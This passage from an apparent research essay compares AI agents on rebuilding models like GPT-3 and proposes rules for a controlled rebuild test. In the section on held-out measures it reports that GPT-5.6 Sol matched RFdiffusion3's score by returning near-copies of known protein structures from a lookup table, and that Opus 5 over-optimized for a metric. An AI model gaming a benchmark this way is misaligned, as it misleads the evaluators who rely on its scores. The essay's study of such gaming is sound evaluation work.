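Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the pretraining result corresponds to a loss of 2.55 against 2.65. Opus 5.5 did clearly better on four of the six tasks. It matched Miles on reinforcement learning, and its lead over Claude Code came from fixing one more bug. The other ten agents did much worse on average, and six of the eleven serving programs earned nothing.

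The weaker agents often failed on details like those that had troubled human teams. Some lost their updates to rounding in BF16, and others reloaded an old learning rate with the saved optimizer state. The three best agents corrected for small differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them, a problem that became widely known only after the main R1 rebuilds.

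The pretraining runs were small. The largest used about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/2,000 of the number used to train GPT-3. The results were also compared with finished software and recipes, rather than with work by people who had the same twelve hours. Ai2 had designed its OLMo 2 recipe for much longer runs, while Opus 5.5 could plan everything around the deadline.

These results don't show what people could do alone, and they make future replications harder to interpret as evidence of that. If a small team rebuilds a training stack in 2027, its agents may have done most of the work. The results also suggest that losing experienced staff is less serious for a company that still has a capable model running on its own machines. Opus 5.5 completed all six tasks for $425 in model fees and roughly 350 GPU-hours. A team that had also lost its AI systems would have to work more like Karpathy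 did on nanochat.

### The distance to today's frontier

The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, number of training tokens and total compute. Developers of leading models now disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new questions and newly included companies. But companies were least open about training data and training compute, two of the things a rebuilding team would most need to know. Meta published a 114-page logbook for OPT, but three years later it released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship model, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

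The replication teams also never set out to write the harness and cluster software that today's agents depend on, or a serving engine for a model like GLM-5.3-Flash. This open-weight model, used in the serving task, has 320 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, and it mixes two kinds of attention. Zhou and colleagues tested the serving software on recorded coding sessions with a median prompt of 89,000 tokens, whereas GPT-3 could take in 2,048.

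Google's copy of Olmo 3 7B is weak evidence about rebuilding a leading model for a different reason. Amirkhanyan and colleagues used Ai2's published data and settings with only a few changes, so they tested whether a team can follow a complete recipe. Nobody outside the company that built a closed model has its recipe. Olmo 3 7B is also small enough to avoid the instabilities that BigScience encountered at 104 billion parameters.

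Lessons from small models sometimes carry over to large ones. Muon, an optimizer invented in the NanoGPT speedrun on a model with 124 million parameters, later helped train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But METR cites research which found that the biggest efficiency gains have come from innovations that help more as models grow, and a small rebuild can miss those innovations.

A strict ban on AI help would also rule out training data that modern recipes rely on. In the task of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, Opus 5.5 took 97% of the training tokens from collections of worked reasoning, which other models usually write. People could write some of this material by hand, but hardly billions of tokens. R1-Zero learned to reason without such examples, which suggests another way, although its pretraining data also contained some AI-written text.

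### How to run a deliberate rebuild test

A better answer would require a test in which a team rebuilds a model under rules fixed beforehand. *ReproBAIT* is a useful precedent, although it tested AI agents rather than people. Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave each agent the training data, one GPU for 12 hours and no internet access.

The organizers should decide exactly which documents the team gets. EleutherAI's volunteers filled gaps in the GPT-3 paper from a recorded talk and from conversations with researchers at other labs, so their project can't show how much the paper alone helped. Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave some agents only a paper's abstract and others the full text. For ProteinMPNN, a tool that designs protein sequences, agents averaged 84.5% of the original's score with the abstract and 92.2% with the full text. This difference may understate how much the paper helps, because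 in 17 of 24 attempts an automated check found possible signs that the agent remembered the tool.

Engineers who have trained large models also remember how they did it. The organizers could instead recruit engineers who have never trained one, but a real rebuild would use the most experienced people available. Testing one team of each kind would be more informative and roughly twice as expensive.

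The team should also have no access to the original model's outputs. The projects that distilled o1 and R1 got high scores without learning how to make either model. This condition is hard to meet because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. Organizers could allow only text from before ChatGPT, but the resulting model would know nothing about recent years. Lin and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained their small search model without other people's weights, a teacher's answers or synthetic data. They admit that tracing every source has to stop somewhere, and they accepted widely used public datasets as starting points. A rebuild test would need a similar limit on how far to trace sources, which the organizers should publish.

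Everyone should also agree in advance on what counts as a match, as the dispute over whether OPT replicated GPT-3 shows. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for success beforehand. The objection is that teams will then work toward the threshold. Opus 5 reached 112.5% of ProteinMPNN's score in one attempt, which the researchers attributed to heavier optimization for that measure rather than a better tool overall. Using several measures would make it harder to optimize for the test, but also harder to decide who passed.

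A threshold also has to be achievable within the computing budget. As a control, the *ReproBAIT* team ran the original developers' code for the same 12 hours. That code reached 89% of the published performance for ProteinMPNN and 0% for the protein-structure generator, RFdiffusion3. An agent that scored zero on RFdiffusion3 may therefore have had too little computing time to score higher, whatever its ability.

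Held-out measures are needed because training loss can mislead. A data-loader bug, for example, made Google's copy of Olmo 3 look better than the original. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues scored pretraining on 4,007 private documents and had each model write the last words of 500 passages, to catch models that predict well only because they can see the text that follows.

But private tests can't catch everything. GPT-5.6 Sol matched RFdiffusion3's score by returning near-copies of known protein structures from a lookup table. The researchers found this by comparing its outputs with a database. Somebody has to do such checks by hand or design them specially. A private test also loses much of its value once the answers leak.

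The team should log its working hours and every use of AI. All four speedrun records that credit an AI agent also credit a person, but nobody recorded how much that person directed the work or how much computing the agent used. Logging is a burden, but banning AI is worse because it makes a representative team harder to recruit. METR (2026) reported in February that more software developers were declining to join its productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so higher pay may help with recruitment. Those who agree to work unaided are probably better at it than most, so a test with volunteers could overstate what the wider workforce can do.

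Finally, the organizers should count all the preliminary work, including failed runs. For Olmo 3, this work took far more computing than the final runs did. Keeping count is cheap, but the work itself could cost an inexperienced team millions of dollars for a model the size of GPT-3.

As a compromise, the team could train a small model completely and then run only the beginning of a large one. BigScience's 104-billion-parameter model at first failed within a few thousand steps. By the compute rule, 3,000 steps of 2 million tokens each on a model of that size take about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, just over 1% of GPT-3's total. At the price and efficiency Cottier assumes for an inexperienced team, one attempt would cost about $32,000 before any discount, so the team could afford many failed attempts. The team would still not encounter problems that appear late in training, such as the three divergences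 near the end of GLM-130B's run.
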